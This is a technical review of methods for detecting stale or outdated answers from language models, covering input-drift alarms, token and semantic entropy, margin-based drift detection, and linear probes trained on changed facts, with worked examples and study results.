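Interest in a topic often surges when no answer about it has changed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) reviews earlier research in which Kashmir Solidarity Day, an annual observance, increased activity on Urdu Wikipedia, and in which the Black Lives Matter movement increased activity on pages about historical events even where there was little or no new information. An operator can allow for an annual observance by comparing the day with the same day last year, but can't do this for a joke. *Temporal evolution of notoriety of Wikipedia pages with origin in social networks* (2017) describes a social media meme that sent readers to the Spanish Wikipedia's page on Copernicus for about seven days. These readers hardly looked at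 related pages, and nothing about Copernicus had changed.

A surge in chatbot logs may come from automated use rather than from people with questions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds massive spikes after September 2024 in the conversation and user counts of WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Conversations that follow a template and look automated also increased greatly at that time, and removing them shrinks the spikes by more than half. An input monitor on that service would have raised alarms over what was apparently scripted traffic.

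Suppose a service covers 1,000 topics, and in a given month the facts change in 20 of them. Ten of those 20 bring a surge that sets off an input alarm, and so do 40 of the 980 topics where nothing changed. An alarm therefore raises the chance that a topic has changed from 2% to 20%. It makes sense to check the 50 topics with alarms first, since that finds half the changes for a twentieth of the work. But the answers are still right for 40 of those topics, and the other 10 changes set off no alarm.

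Telling these cases apart requires information about the world. *From Events to Trending* (2026) describes a chatbot system that identifies trending queries by matching incoming queries against a database of current events. Its F1 score, which combines the share of trending queries it found with the share of its matches that were correct, reached as high as 0.91. The database supplies information the queries lack, but a correct match shows only that a query concerns a current event, not whether that event changed the answer.

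### Monitors that did track errors

Label-free monitors can work well when inputs shift towards material that a model handles badly, as they often do. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested whether they could use entropy to estimate a model's accuracy on a new kind of question. At each token of an answer, they computed the entropy over the 20 most probable next tokens. They summarised these entropies in a few statistics, such as the mean, maximum and spread, and trained a small classifier on labelled answers to estimate from these statistics the probability that an answer is correct. They averaged these probabilities over a set of answers to estimate the model's accuracy on that set.

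The first experiment used nine open-weight models and ten sets of maths and science problems. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a classifier on only two of the sets, one easy and one very hard, and used it to estimate accuracy on the other eight. For eight of the nine models, the estimates correlated with true accuracy at 0.90 or more and were off by 3 to 13 percentage points on average. The estimates were best for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, with a correlation of 0.99 and an average error of 3 points. A simpler method, which counts how many answers have a maximum entropy below a threshold, did slightly better across all the training sets they tried.

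The second experiment was closer to live monitoring. The models answered real users' prompts in 11 categories, and another language model graded the answers. For each category, a classifier trained on the other ten estimated the score. For four models, the estimates correlated with the grades at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and with only 11 categories, none was distinguishable from zero.

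Every test in both experiments used a kind of question that the classifier had not seen, but the correct answers did not change over time. A maths problem has the same solution every year, and the models did worse on some sets because the problems were harder, which also made the models less certain. When a new person takes office, the question of who holds it becomes no harder for the model, so nothing raises the entropy. The second experiment also could not have revealed outdated answers if the grading model's knowledge was equally out of date.

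Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, come closer to the problem of time. They trained two text classifiers on one period and applied them to later ones without retraining. One was trained on data from January 2026 and run until May to predict which posts from eleven Telegram channels reporting on war would be heavily forwarded. The other was trained on data from 2019 and run until 2023 to predict which Reddit posts about climate would be popular. Their monitor combines input drift, changes in which features drive the predictions, and uncertainty. The published readings are for uncertainty, measured as 1 minus the highest class probability and averaged over all posts.

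| Period | Reading | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telegram, January | 0.212 | 13.4% |
| Telegram, March | 0.247 | 27.5% |
| Telegram, May | 0.242 | 34.6% |
| Reddit, 2019 | 0.241 | 15.3% |
| Reddit, 2021 | 0.263 | 31.8% |
| Reddit, 2023 | 0.268 | 34.5% |

Shakhovska and colleagues report rank correlations between the monitor's reading and the error of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit, each based on five periods. Five readings in random order would reach 0.60 about one time in six and 0.90 about one time in 24, so the Telegram result is weak evidence and the Reddit result is fairly good evidence. Each reading comes from the same period as the error it is compared with, although the paper describes the monitor as anticipating errors. The monitor's advantage is that an operator can have the reading before the labels arrive.

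The inputs certainly changed, since a classifier trained to tell March's Telegram posts from January's did so with an AUROC of about 0.87. But by May the AUROC had fallen to about 0.79 and measured uncertainty had also fallen slightly, while the error rate kept rising. The audience's tastes may have changed, so that the same post would have been forwarded more in January than in May. That would be a concept shift, but the data are not enough to confirm or rule this out.

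The monitor was still useful for deciding which predictions to withhold. When the Telegram classifier labeled only the 70% of cases with the lowest estimated risk, its error fell from 29% to 23%, and the same rule cut error on Reddit from 32% to 27%. However, both systems only choose between two labels and don't have to recall facts.

### Watching the region near a decision boundary

Earlier work tried to ignore harmless input shifts by monitoring only the cases that are difficult for a classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, did this with a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary and leaves a margin on either side. A case x lies inside the margin when |w·x + b| ≤ 1, where w and b define the boundary. Their monitor tracks the share of cases inside the margin and raises an alarm when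 that share moves more than two standard deviations from its usual value in either direction. The method uses labels only after an alarm, to check whether accuracy has fallen.

In a test with artificial data, Sethi and Kantardzic moved the points by the same distance in two opposite directions. A monitor that compared the whole input distributions read 0.58 both times. When the points moved away from the classifier's boundary, the margin share changed by 0.04 and the classifier made no extra errors. When they moved towards it, the share rose by 0.42 and errors rose by 5 percentage points. On four streams of spam, phishing and network attacks, their margin-based method came within 1.3 points of a fully labelled system's accuracy, on average, while requesting labels for 5% to 19% of the data. Inputs and errors tend to move together in this setting because attackers change what they send.

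This method also misses some changes. In another artificial test, the points moved a long way without entering the margin, and errors rose by 50 percentage points while the margin share changed by only 0.05. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic shifts rare in practice, and the whole-distribution monitor did detect this one. Neither monitor can detect a change in the labels alone, when the points stay where they are.

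Open-ended answers have no clear equivalent of the margin, the distance between an input and a classifier's decision boundary. A spam filter has one boundary between two outputs, and both remain possible answers however the mail changes, but a language model can answer "Who is the Pope?" with any string of words. The closest substitute for the margin is the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers. Those may be "Francis" and "Pope Francis", and a near tie between them doesn't indicate doubt about the fact. Grouping answers by meaning solves this problem, but a harder one remains. The correct answer has changed from Francis to Leo XIV, and a model trained before the conclave has no training data that would put the question near the boundary between those two answers.

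## What a model's confidence measures, and what it leaves out

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and most measures of its confidence are based on those probabilities. They show how strongly the model's training favours one answer over the alternatives. They are often a good guide to whether the answer was right when training ended, but they don't reflect what has happened since.

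### Three measures of confidence

Let x be a question and s an answer made up of the tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The model chooses each token in light of the question and the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(s|x) = P(s₁|x) × P(s₂|s₁, x) × … × P(sₙ|s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, x).

An answer's *token probability* is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Longer answers tend to score lower because the product includes more numbers below 1, so many monitors use the average log probability per token instead.

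The *entropy* of the model's possible answers is

H(x) = −Σ P(s|x) ln P(s|x), summed over every answer s.

The entropy of a model's answers is zero when one answer has all the probability. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice a program estimates entropy by sampling a few answers and averaging −ln P(s|x) over them, where P(s|x) is the probability the model gives to answer s for prompt x.

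Entropy treats "Francis" and "Pope Francis" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, correct for this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes that judgement. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy over the groups:

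SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) ln P(c|x), summed over every meaning c.

Here P(c|x) is the total probability of the answers that mean c. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of the ten samples that mean c can be used as an estimate, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.

Suppose a model trained before April 2025 answers "Who is the Pope?" ten times. It writes "Francis" five times, "Pope Francis" three times and "It is Pope Francis" twice, and its probabilities match those shares. In "Pope Francis", the first token has a probability of 0.3 and the second a probability of 1, so the wording has a probability of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The most likely wording, "Francis", has a token probability of 0.5. The entropy over the three wordings is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. All ten answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with a probability of 1, and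 the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

Suppose someone asks the same model for the mayor of a small town that its training text barely mentions. The ten answers name seven people, none of whom has ever been mayor. One name comes up three times, twice as "Anna Berg" and once as "Mayor Anna Berg". A second name comes up twice in the same wording, and five others come up once each. If the probabilities again match the shares, no wording has a probability above 0.2. Two wordings have that probability and six have 0.1, so the entropy is 2.03. Grouping the two versions of Anna Berg gives a slightly lower semantic entropy of 1.83.

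| | Pope, March 2025 | Pope, June 2025 | Small-town mayor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the likeliest wording | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 1.03 | 2.03 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0 | 1.83 |
| The answer | Correct | Stale | Fabricated |

Semantic entropy gives the clearest contrast between the pope and the mayor. None of the three measures differs between March and June.

### What ten matching answers show

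Ten samples from one model are ten draws from the same probability distribution, which training has already fixed. More samples give a better estimate of that distribution, much as reading more copies of a 2024 almanac would make a reader surer of what that edition contains.

Agreement between samples is still good evidence against fabrication. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 correctly, 100 with outdated answers and 100 with fabricated ones. All ten samples agree 90% of the time when the answer comes from the model's training text, whether or not it is still true, and 5% of the time when the model fabricates. The samples then agree on 720 correct answers, 90 outdated ones and 5 fabricated ones. Among these 815 answers, the fabricated share has fallen from 10% to 0.6%, but the outdated share has risen from 10% to 11%. The ratio of correct to outdated answers is unchanged at eight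 to one.

Samples can also agree because the sampling temperature is low, a setting that favours the most likely tokens, regardless of what the model has learned. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out that a low temperature makes answers more consistent without making them more correct. At a temperature of zero, the model in the example would name the same invented mayor ten times and its semantic entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.

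Farquhar and colleagues' method targets what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. But they write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and that it isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data. An outdated answer is also consistent, although the text behind it was accurate when it was written.

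Kang and colleagues argue that an uncertainty score belongs to a fixed snapshot of a model, so when an answer goes out of date the score "will not reflect this temporal drift". Their example is how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year, but the training text probably contains many different totals, so a model might well vary its answers and show high entropy from the start. Who is pope is a better example, because years of text agree on one name, which makes an outdated answer harder to detect. Kang and colleagues don't test their argument in the survey, but it fits the near-chance AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 that Elbadry and colleagues report for existing uncertainty, consistency and correctness methods on facts that had changed.

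### How training makes an old answer confident

During its initial training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose that, in a given context, a share q(y) of the training passages continue with the name y, and the model gives that name the probability p(y). Training reduces the model's average loss, −Σ q(y) ln p(y), which is smallest when p(y) equals q(y) for every name. If 98 of 100 passages name Francis, the loss is smallest when the model gives Francis a probability of 0.98. That probability measures how far the passages agree, and passages written over twelve years can agree almost perfectly on a name that is now wrong.

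A model whose training text ends before a change has seen no passages with the new name, and one whose text ends shortly after it has seen few. Francis was pope for just over twelve years. If text about the papacy appeared at a steady rate, fewer than 1% of the relevant passages in a training set that ended five weeks after his successor's election would contain the successor's name. The real share would be higher because a conclave gets heavy coverage, but a routine change, such as a new dose on a drug label, does not. A date in the prompt or the passage can help a model tell the periods before and after a change apart.

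A model's knowledge thins out before its official cutoff, probably partly because people keep writing about a period for years afterwards. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked Llama-3.3-70B for dated American economic facts, such as the inflation rate in a particular month. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. Similarly, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on up-to-date medical recommendations declines roughly linearly over time, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

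The same work found that models' accuracy on historical guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones, and that their answers fluctuated irregularly from one year to the next. So a model learns a changing fact as a mixture of passages from different years, not as a list of dated answers from which it can read off the latest. Its confidence depends on that mixture.

### Outdated answers when newer ones were available

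Models also give outdated answers when the newer answer came out before their cutoff. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built evolveQA, a benchmark of such cases, from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud service announcements and the World Health Organization's disease outbreak reports. One question is how many of Amazon's cloud regions support Kendra, its search service. For each of the 12 models tested, Nakshatri and colleagues based the correct answer only on documents published before that model's cutoff and kept only questions whose answers had changed by then.

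The models' accuracy ranged from 12% to 51% when they answered in free text and from 53% to 76% when they chose from a list of options. Between 23% and 54% of the free-text answers were outdated, and outdated answers were more common than ones that had never been right. Accuracy was low partly because the subjects are obscure. Even on Amazon facts that had not changed, for instance, GPT-5-mini got only 55% right, compared with 30% of the changing ones in free text.

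Nakshatri and colleagues then checked which answer a model chose from the list for each question it had given an outdated answer to. On average, the models picked the current answer in 32% of these cases for disease outbreaks, 41% for Microsoft's services and 45% for Amazon's. The researchers conclude that the models contained the newer fact but often failed to retrieve it. That is plausible, though some of the correct choices may have been luck, since a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

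Outdated answers still interfered when models chose from a list. When Nakshatri and colleagues considered only questions with an outdated answer among the wrong options, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 15% on Amazon's services and on disease outbreaks. Putting the current date in the prompt generally didn't help models answer in free text. Specifying which service and feature the question was about produced gains of up to 11%.

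All of this concerns facts whose new value was public before the cutoff and was probably in the training data. For these facts, a more specific prompt can sometimes bring out the newer answer. A model that has learned both values may also alternate between them across samples, which would raise its semantic entropy. Neither is possible when a fact changes after the cutoff, because the model has not learned the new value. Even if a list of options included Leo XIV, an older model would have no reason to choose him over Francis.

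### Lower confidence on facts that can change

Some evidence does link confidence to time. For *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) collected about 47,000 queries from Wikidata on three kinds of fact: immutable facts with one answer, such as a person's birthplace; immutable facts with several answers, such as the countries that border France; and mutable facts, such as the team a footballer plays for. They put the queries to six models and measured confidence as the probability of the first token of each answer.

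| Model | Immutable, one answer | Immutable, several answers | Mutable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca (LLaMA tuned to follow instructions) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Falcon | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

All six models were least confident about mutable facts. A model divides its probability among the answers to any question that has several, and a mutable fact has several, spread over the years of the training text. The facts in the middle column also have several answers, so only the further drop from that column to the last one points to mutability itself. For Llama-2, that further drop is 0.13 of the total drop of 0.27.

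The chat version of Llama-2 was much more confident throughout, and its confidence stayed close to 0.8, with a total drop of only 0.09. Its accuracy fell much further, from 56 on immutable facts with one answer to 32 on mutable facts, on a 0-to-100 score for word overlap with the correct answer. Tuning a model for conversation doesn't always narrow the confidence gap, though. Alpaca's gap of 0.21 is larger than LLaMA's 0.14, and Falcon's barely changed. All six models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current systems.

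*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) later tested somewhat newer and larger models. It measured the uncertainty of 11 open-weight models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 400 questions that people had put to a chat assistant, half of them mutable. The correlation between uncertainty and mutability was between 0.17 and 0.35, so uncertainty accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. Pletenev and colleagues see a weak tendency for the correlation to be stronger in larger models, but among the Llama 3.1 models it was higher for the 8-billion-parameter version (0.33) than for the 70-billion one (about 0.2).

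Asking models directly whether the answer to a question would stay the same over time worked better. In tests by Pletenev and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had an average F1 score of 0.875 across seven languages and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, compared with 0.637 for random answers. Fierro and colleagues found that linear probes on their models' activations could separate facts that can change from facts that can't, usually with more than 80% accuracy. So these models contain a fair amount of information about which facts can change, but their confidence in an answer reflects only a little of it.

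A *changed fact* is a *mutable fact* that has changed since the model's training cutoff. The pope's identity was a mutable fact throughout Francis's papacy, but it became a changed fact only when Leo XIV took office. A model that was less confident about popes than about birthplaces would have shown the same difference in March 2025, before the change, and in June, after it.

Testing a monitor on a mix of mutable and immutable facts can make it look better at detecting changes than it is. Suppose a test contains 500 immutable facts, 400 mutable facts that haven't changed and 100 that have. A score that perfectly separates mutable from immutable facts, but contains no information about which mutable facts have changed, ranks every changed fact above the 500 immutable ones and ties it with the 400 unchanged mutable ones. If ties count as half, the AUROC for detecting changed facts is (500 +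 200)/900, or about 0.78. Among the mutable facts alone, it is 0.5. A fair test therefore has to compare changed facts with unchanged facts of the same kind.

### Whether models warn that an answer may be out of date

A model could also express doubt in words, whatever its probabilities are. Qian and colleagues tested this on models without web access, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts on topics such as American inflation, interest rates and share prices. One version of each question lists every candidate value twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with an admission that it is guessing. Another version asks only for the value.

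GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts, but when it only had to pick a value, it got 76% right on the questions that count towards the accuracy score. Those questions exclude numerical facts that it could have answered by repeating the previous month's figure. It was right about 61% of the facts it had said it didn't know, when guessing would have given about 27%. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, was overconfident and kept claiming to know values until early 2023, long after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

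GPT-5's admissions of ignorance were somewhat informative. When it said it didn't know a fact, it still answered correctly 75% of the time if the fact fell within the period it knew about, but only 33% of the time if the fact came later. The phrasing of the question had a much larger effect on what it claimed to know. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a given date in the past, the rate at which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

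These questions all name a date, so their answers, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, do not change. FinDendro therefore tests whether a model can tell where its knowledge ends, which is easier than recognising that an undated question has a newer answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the second ability, because it includes questions whose answers have changed since the most recent cutoff among the models tested. It counts a reply as an abstention if the model declines to answer or adds a caveat about uncertainty. On these questions, the more accurate models were *less* likely to abstain. This may be because a model that has learned more facts has more old answers to give.

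Across the whole benchmark, which also covers problems such as false premises and missing information, two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often. The study's models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and even GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

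Operators can also write such warnings into their products, which makes it hard to tell what a model would say unprompted. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) quotes from the system prompts of two assistants. Claude's includes a cutoff of the beginning of August 2025 and instructions to acknowledge that its answer may be outdated and direct the user to web search. Grok's includes the claim that its knowledge is continuously updated, with "no strict knowledge cutoff". Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable too because, as Pęzik and colleagues note, a model may give a date that is too early while fabricating details of events from well after its training.

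None of these studies measures how often a current model, asked a simple question such as who the pope is, mentions its training cutoff without being told to. Such a warning could lead the user to check the answer, but a model that isn't updated would be just as likely to give it before the correct answer changed as after.

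## How uncertainty measures and internal probes perform on outdated answers

Elbadry and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether confidence measures can detect facts that have changed since a model's training cutoff. Nearly all the measures scored close to chance, while a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations did much better. Both results need qualification, because most of the wrong answers in the test were not outdated, and the classifier was trained on records newer than every model in the study.

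### The questions, the models and the answers they gave

The dataset contains 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata. Each fact concerns who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, and has a dated list of successive holders. Every question names a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" Elbadry and colleagues kept only years in which one holder served throughout, so each question has a single right answer. This rule excludes questions about handover years, such as "Who is the Pope in 2025?", although a monitor would be most useful in those years.

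The six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. A fact counts as changed for a model if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder on 27 April 2026, the date of the Wikidata snapshot. The same fact can therefore count as changed for one model and unchanged for another.

The study sorts answers into five categories. Adding up its counts for the six models gives these totals:

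| Category | The fact since the cutoff | Whom the answer names | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable-correct | Unchanged | The right holder | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | Unchanged | Someone who left before the cutoff | 1,903 |
| Stale recall | Changed | Someone who left before the cutoff | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | Changed | The holder at the cutoff | 396 |
| Confabulation | Changed | Nobody on the timeline | 2,139 |

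These categories cover only about a third of the 21,066 answers. Another 12,473 were also wrong answers about unchanged facts, and the remaining 1,086 fit none of these groups. The models are small and many of the posts are obscure (one is coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva), so it isn't surprising that the models were usually wrong. But only 850 answers, or 4% of the total, were stale. Even on changed facts, fabricated answers outnumbered stale ones by five to two. A score that identifies changed facts well in this dataset is therefore mostly identifying facts on which the model made up a name.

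Questions about changed facts mostly concern years after the cutoff, but many questions about unchanged facts concern earlier years. A classifier could therefore score well by relying only on the year in the question, such as 2025. To limit this shortcut, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested their classifier only on questions about years after each model's cutoff year, and they tested the confidence measures on the same restricted set.

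### Why the confidence measures scored near chance

On those questions, measures computed from a model's outputs, such as token entropy, answer probability, answer length and semantic entropy, had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54. Three existing kinds of probe, which read the model's activations, did little better, at 0.53 to 0.56. One is trained to tell true statements from false ones, another finds a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, and the third predicts semantic entropy from a single pass through the model.

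It would be easy to conclude that entropy contains no information about stale answers. But the AUROC here compares changed facts with unchanged ones, and models got most of the unchanged ones wrong too. Take Llama-2, which gave 2,020 answers about unchanged facts, of which 279 were right. Imagine a perfect error detector that gives every wrong answer the same high score and every right answer the same low one. If the model is wrong about every changed fact, each of those answers outranks the 279 right answers and ties with the other 1,741. The detector's AUROC is

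(279 + ½ × 1,741) / 2,020 = 0.57.

For the six models, this figure ranges from 0.54 to 0.62 and averages 0.58. The counts cover all years, so the figure for the restricted set will be somewhat different. Still, the measures' scores of 0.49 to 0.54 look less poor compared with 0.58 than with 1. A measure could detect errors well and still score near chance on this test, because flagging an error about an unchanged fact lowers its score.

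An operator probably cares more about whether entropy separates stale answers from correct ones. Elbadry and colleagues set an entropy alarm at the 80th percentile and found that it missed 55% of stale recalls on average, ranging from 37% on Llama-3.1 to 72% on Qwen-2.5. This is poor, but better than chance if the percentile is taken over all answers, because the alarm then flags one answer in five, and a random alarm that flagged as many would miss 80% of stale recalls.

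Elbadry and colleagues also report that 31% of stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer. If entropy didn't help tell the two apart, the figure would be 50%. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 31% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. In the paper's first version, mean entropy was also higher for stale recalls (1.99) than for stable-correct answers (1.12), and it was highest for confabulations (2.93). So these models were, on average, less sure of their stale recalls than of their correct answers, but the two groups overlapped a great deal.

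Because of the overlap, moving the threshold only trades missed answers for false alarms. A threshold that suits one service may also be wrong for another. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns of this for an entropy monitor tuned on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and advises operators to recalibrate on their own data. It also notes that a model trained to decline a question produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so an entropy monitor cannot distinguish that refusal from a confident correct answer.

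### How many stale facts each measure catches

A second test is closer to how an operator might use such a score. Elbadry and colleagues ranked the test questions by each score, looked up the top 20% in a dated knowledge base, and counted how many of the stale facts they caught.

| Score used to choose what to check | Stale facts caught |
| --- | --- |
| None (random choice) | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
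| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Probe trained on changed facts | 63% |

First-token entropy caught more than twice as many stale facts as random checking, which is evidence against the claim that confidence measures cannot detect outdated answers. Its benefit for overall accuracy was smaller. With a fifth of the questions checked, accuracy was 71.7% for random choice, 73.0% for first-token entropy and 76.5% for the probe trained on changed facts. Every lookup in this simulation returned the right answer, which a real search would not always do.

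The figure for random choice also helps explain why entropy did so much better here than in the AUROC test. If a is accuracy before any checking, then a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.717, so a is about 65%. At most 18% of answers in the whole dataset were right, so the simulation must leave out many of the wrong answers or score them differently. With fewer errors about unchanged facts, high entropy is a better sign that an answer is worth checking, as we would expect from the calculation for the perfect error detector.

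A further test on four of the models again weakens the case for entropy. It includes only answers that name somebody on the timeline, which excludes fabricated names. With 20% of questions sent for retrieval, semantic entropy caught an average of 22% of the stale answers, and asking the model how likely its answer was to be true caught 32%. The probe trained on changed facts caught 66%. Elbadry and colleagues say this test targets "confidently wrong" answers. If they used confidence to select those answers, the confidence measures were bound to do badly, but if the phrase is only a description, the result is good evidence that these measures miss most stale answers.

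The gap between first-token entropy and semantic entropy may not hold on other tasks. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports the opposite order for small models on multiple-choice questions. The models answered in a few tokens, often with a probability above 0.999 on each, so token entropy was almost zero even when the answer was wrong. One model answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Five samples drawn at a probability of 0.999 would almost certainly agree, so the two measurements presumably come from different sampling settings, which is another reason not to generalize from either ranking.

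### The missing result for answers that were right at the cutoff

The 55% miss rate covers only stale recalls, in which the model names someone who had left before its cutoff. It excludes answers that became outdated after the cutoff, such as Llama-2's naming of Tom Wolf, who was still governor of Pennsylvania at that point.

Elbadry and colleagues report only the number of answers in the obsolete-current group. They give no separate entropy miss rate or probe score for it, even though it is nearly as large as the stale recall group (396 answers against 454). The test on answers that name a real holder appears to pool the two groups.

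The miss rate could be higher for obsolete-current answers, because the model hasn't learned a later officeholder's name that could compete with its answer and raise entropy. But someone who took office shortly before the cutoff may have had little coverage, which would make the model less sure of that name. The published results don't show which effect is larger, but it probably depends on how long the last holder had been in office.

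### A probe trained on changed facts

The classifier that did best is a linear probe, which Elbadry and colleagues call the drift probe. As a model produces the first meaningful token of its answer, each layer holds a list of a few thousand numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

ŷ = σ(w · h + b),

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts w and b so that ŷ is close to 1 for changed facts and close to 0 for unchanged ones. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero.

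The researchers trained a separate probe for each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about one fact in the same set so that the probe couldn't memorise that a particular post had a new holder. They repeated examples from the rarer class to balance the training data, and used cross-validation within the training facts to choose the layer and the penalty strength.

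| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 |

Restricting the questions to later years lowers the AUROC by 0.09 on average, so the year in the question was providing a shortcut. The three models with the latest cutoff also have the lowest scores in the last column. They come from different families than the other three, so the cause could be the models themselves. But it may just be harder to predict which posts will have a new holder within two years than within three and a half. Companies usually put a model into service much sooner than that.

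A follow-up test showed that the drift probe does more than recognise the names of former office-holders. Stale recalls and anachronisms both name a former office-holder, so a probe that only recognised those names would give them similar scores. The drift probe scored stale recalls higher on every model. On Llama-2, the average scores before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale were +4.09 for stale recalls and −5.66 for anachronisms.

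The probe also works within each kind of fact, so it is not just distinguishing coaches from company owners. Averaged over the six models, its AUROC was 0.93 for heads of government, 0.92 for coaches, 0.87 for chairs and 0.81 for owners. These figures cover posts that had changed hands at least once before the cutoff. The overall AUROC was 0.91 for those posts and 0.78 for posts with no recorded change before the cutoff.

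Elbadry and colleagues also extended the dataset to 18 kinds of fact, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.821. This may be the most useful result in the paper, because training the probe requires a list of which facts have changed. Anyone who has such a list can look up the facts on it, so the probe saves work only on facts that are missing from the list.

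Rewording the questions made little difference to the probes' performance. The researchers trained probes for four of the models on the original wording and tested them, without retraining, on four other formats, including an indirect question and one with corrupted characters. The mean AUROC was 0.914 on the original wording and between 0.890 and 0.920 on the others. In a test on five models, removing references to time from the prompts reduced the mean AUROC from 0.919 to 0.881. All of these prompts were short and in English.

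Another probe, trained on changed facts alone, separated stale recalls from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, averaging 0.96. If this holds up elsewhere, an operator could use the probe to tell whether a wrong answer needs a newer source or was never based on any source. However, the sample is small for some models. Qwen-2.5 produced only 18 stale recalls in the dataset, and its AUROC of 0.89 has a confidence interval of ±0.11.

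### Is staleness separate from uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that their probe succeeds where others fail because models encode staleness separately from correctness and uncertainty. They compared the drift probe's weights with those of probes trained on correctness and uncertainty, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They first retrained all the probes with a different penalty, because weights that are mostly zeros can look perpendicular just because their nonzero entries are in different positions. None of the twelve cosines was larger than 0.090 in absolute value, and the median was 0.025.

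Small cosines are weak evidence, however, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per layer, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

Removing the other two directions from the activations is a better test. If W is a matrix whose columns are the correctness and uncertainty directions, then

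h⊥ = h − W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh

is what remains of h once everything along those directions has gone. A new drift probe trained on h⊥ had nearly the same AUROC as before, with a change of at most 0.002 on any model. So the drift probe does not depend on the particular directions that the other two probes use. Uncertainty could still be spread over many directions, but in the paper's first version, removing ten directions for either property lowered the AUROC by little more than 0.01 at most.

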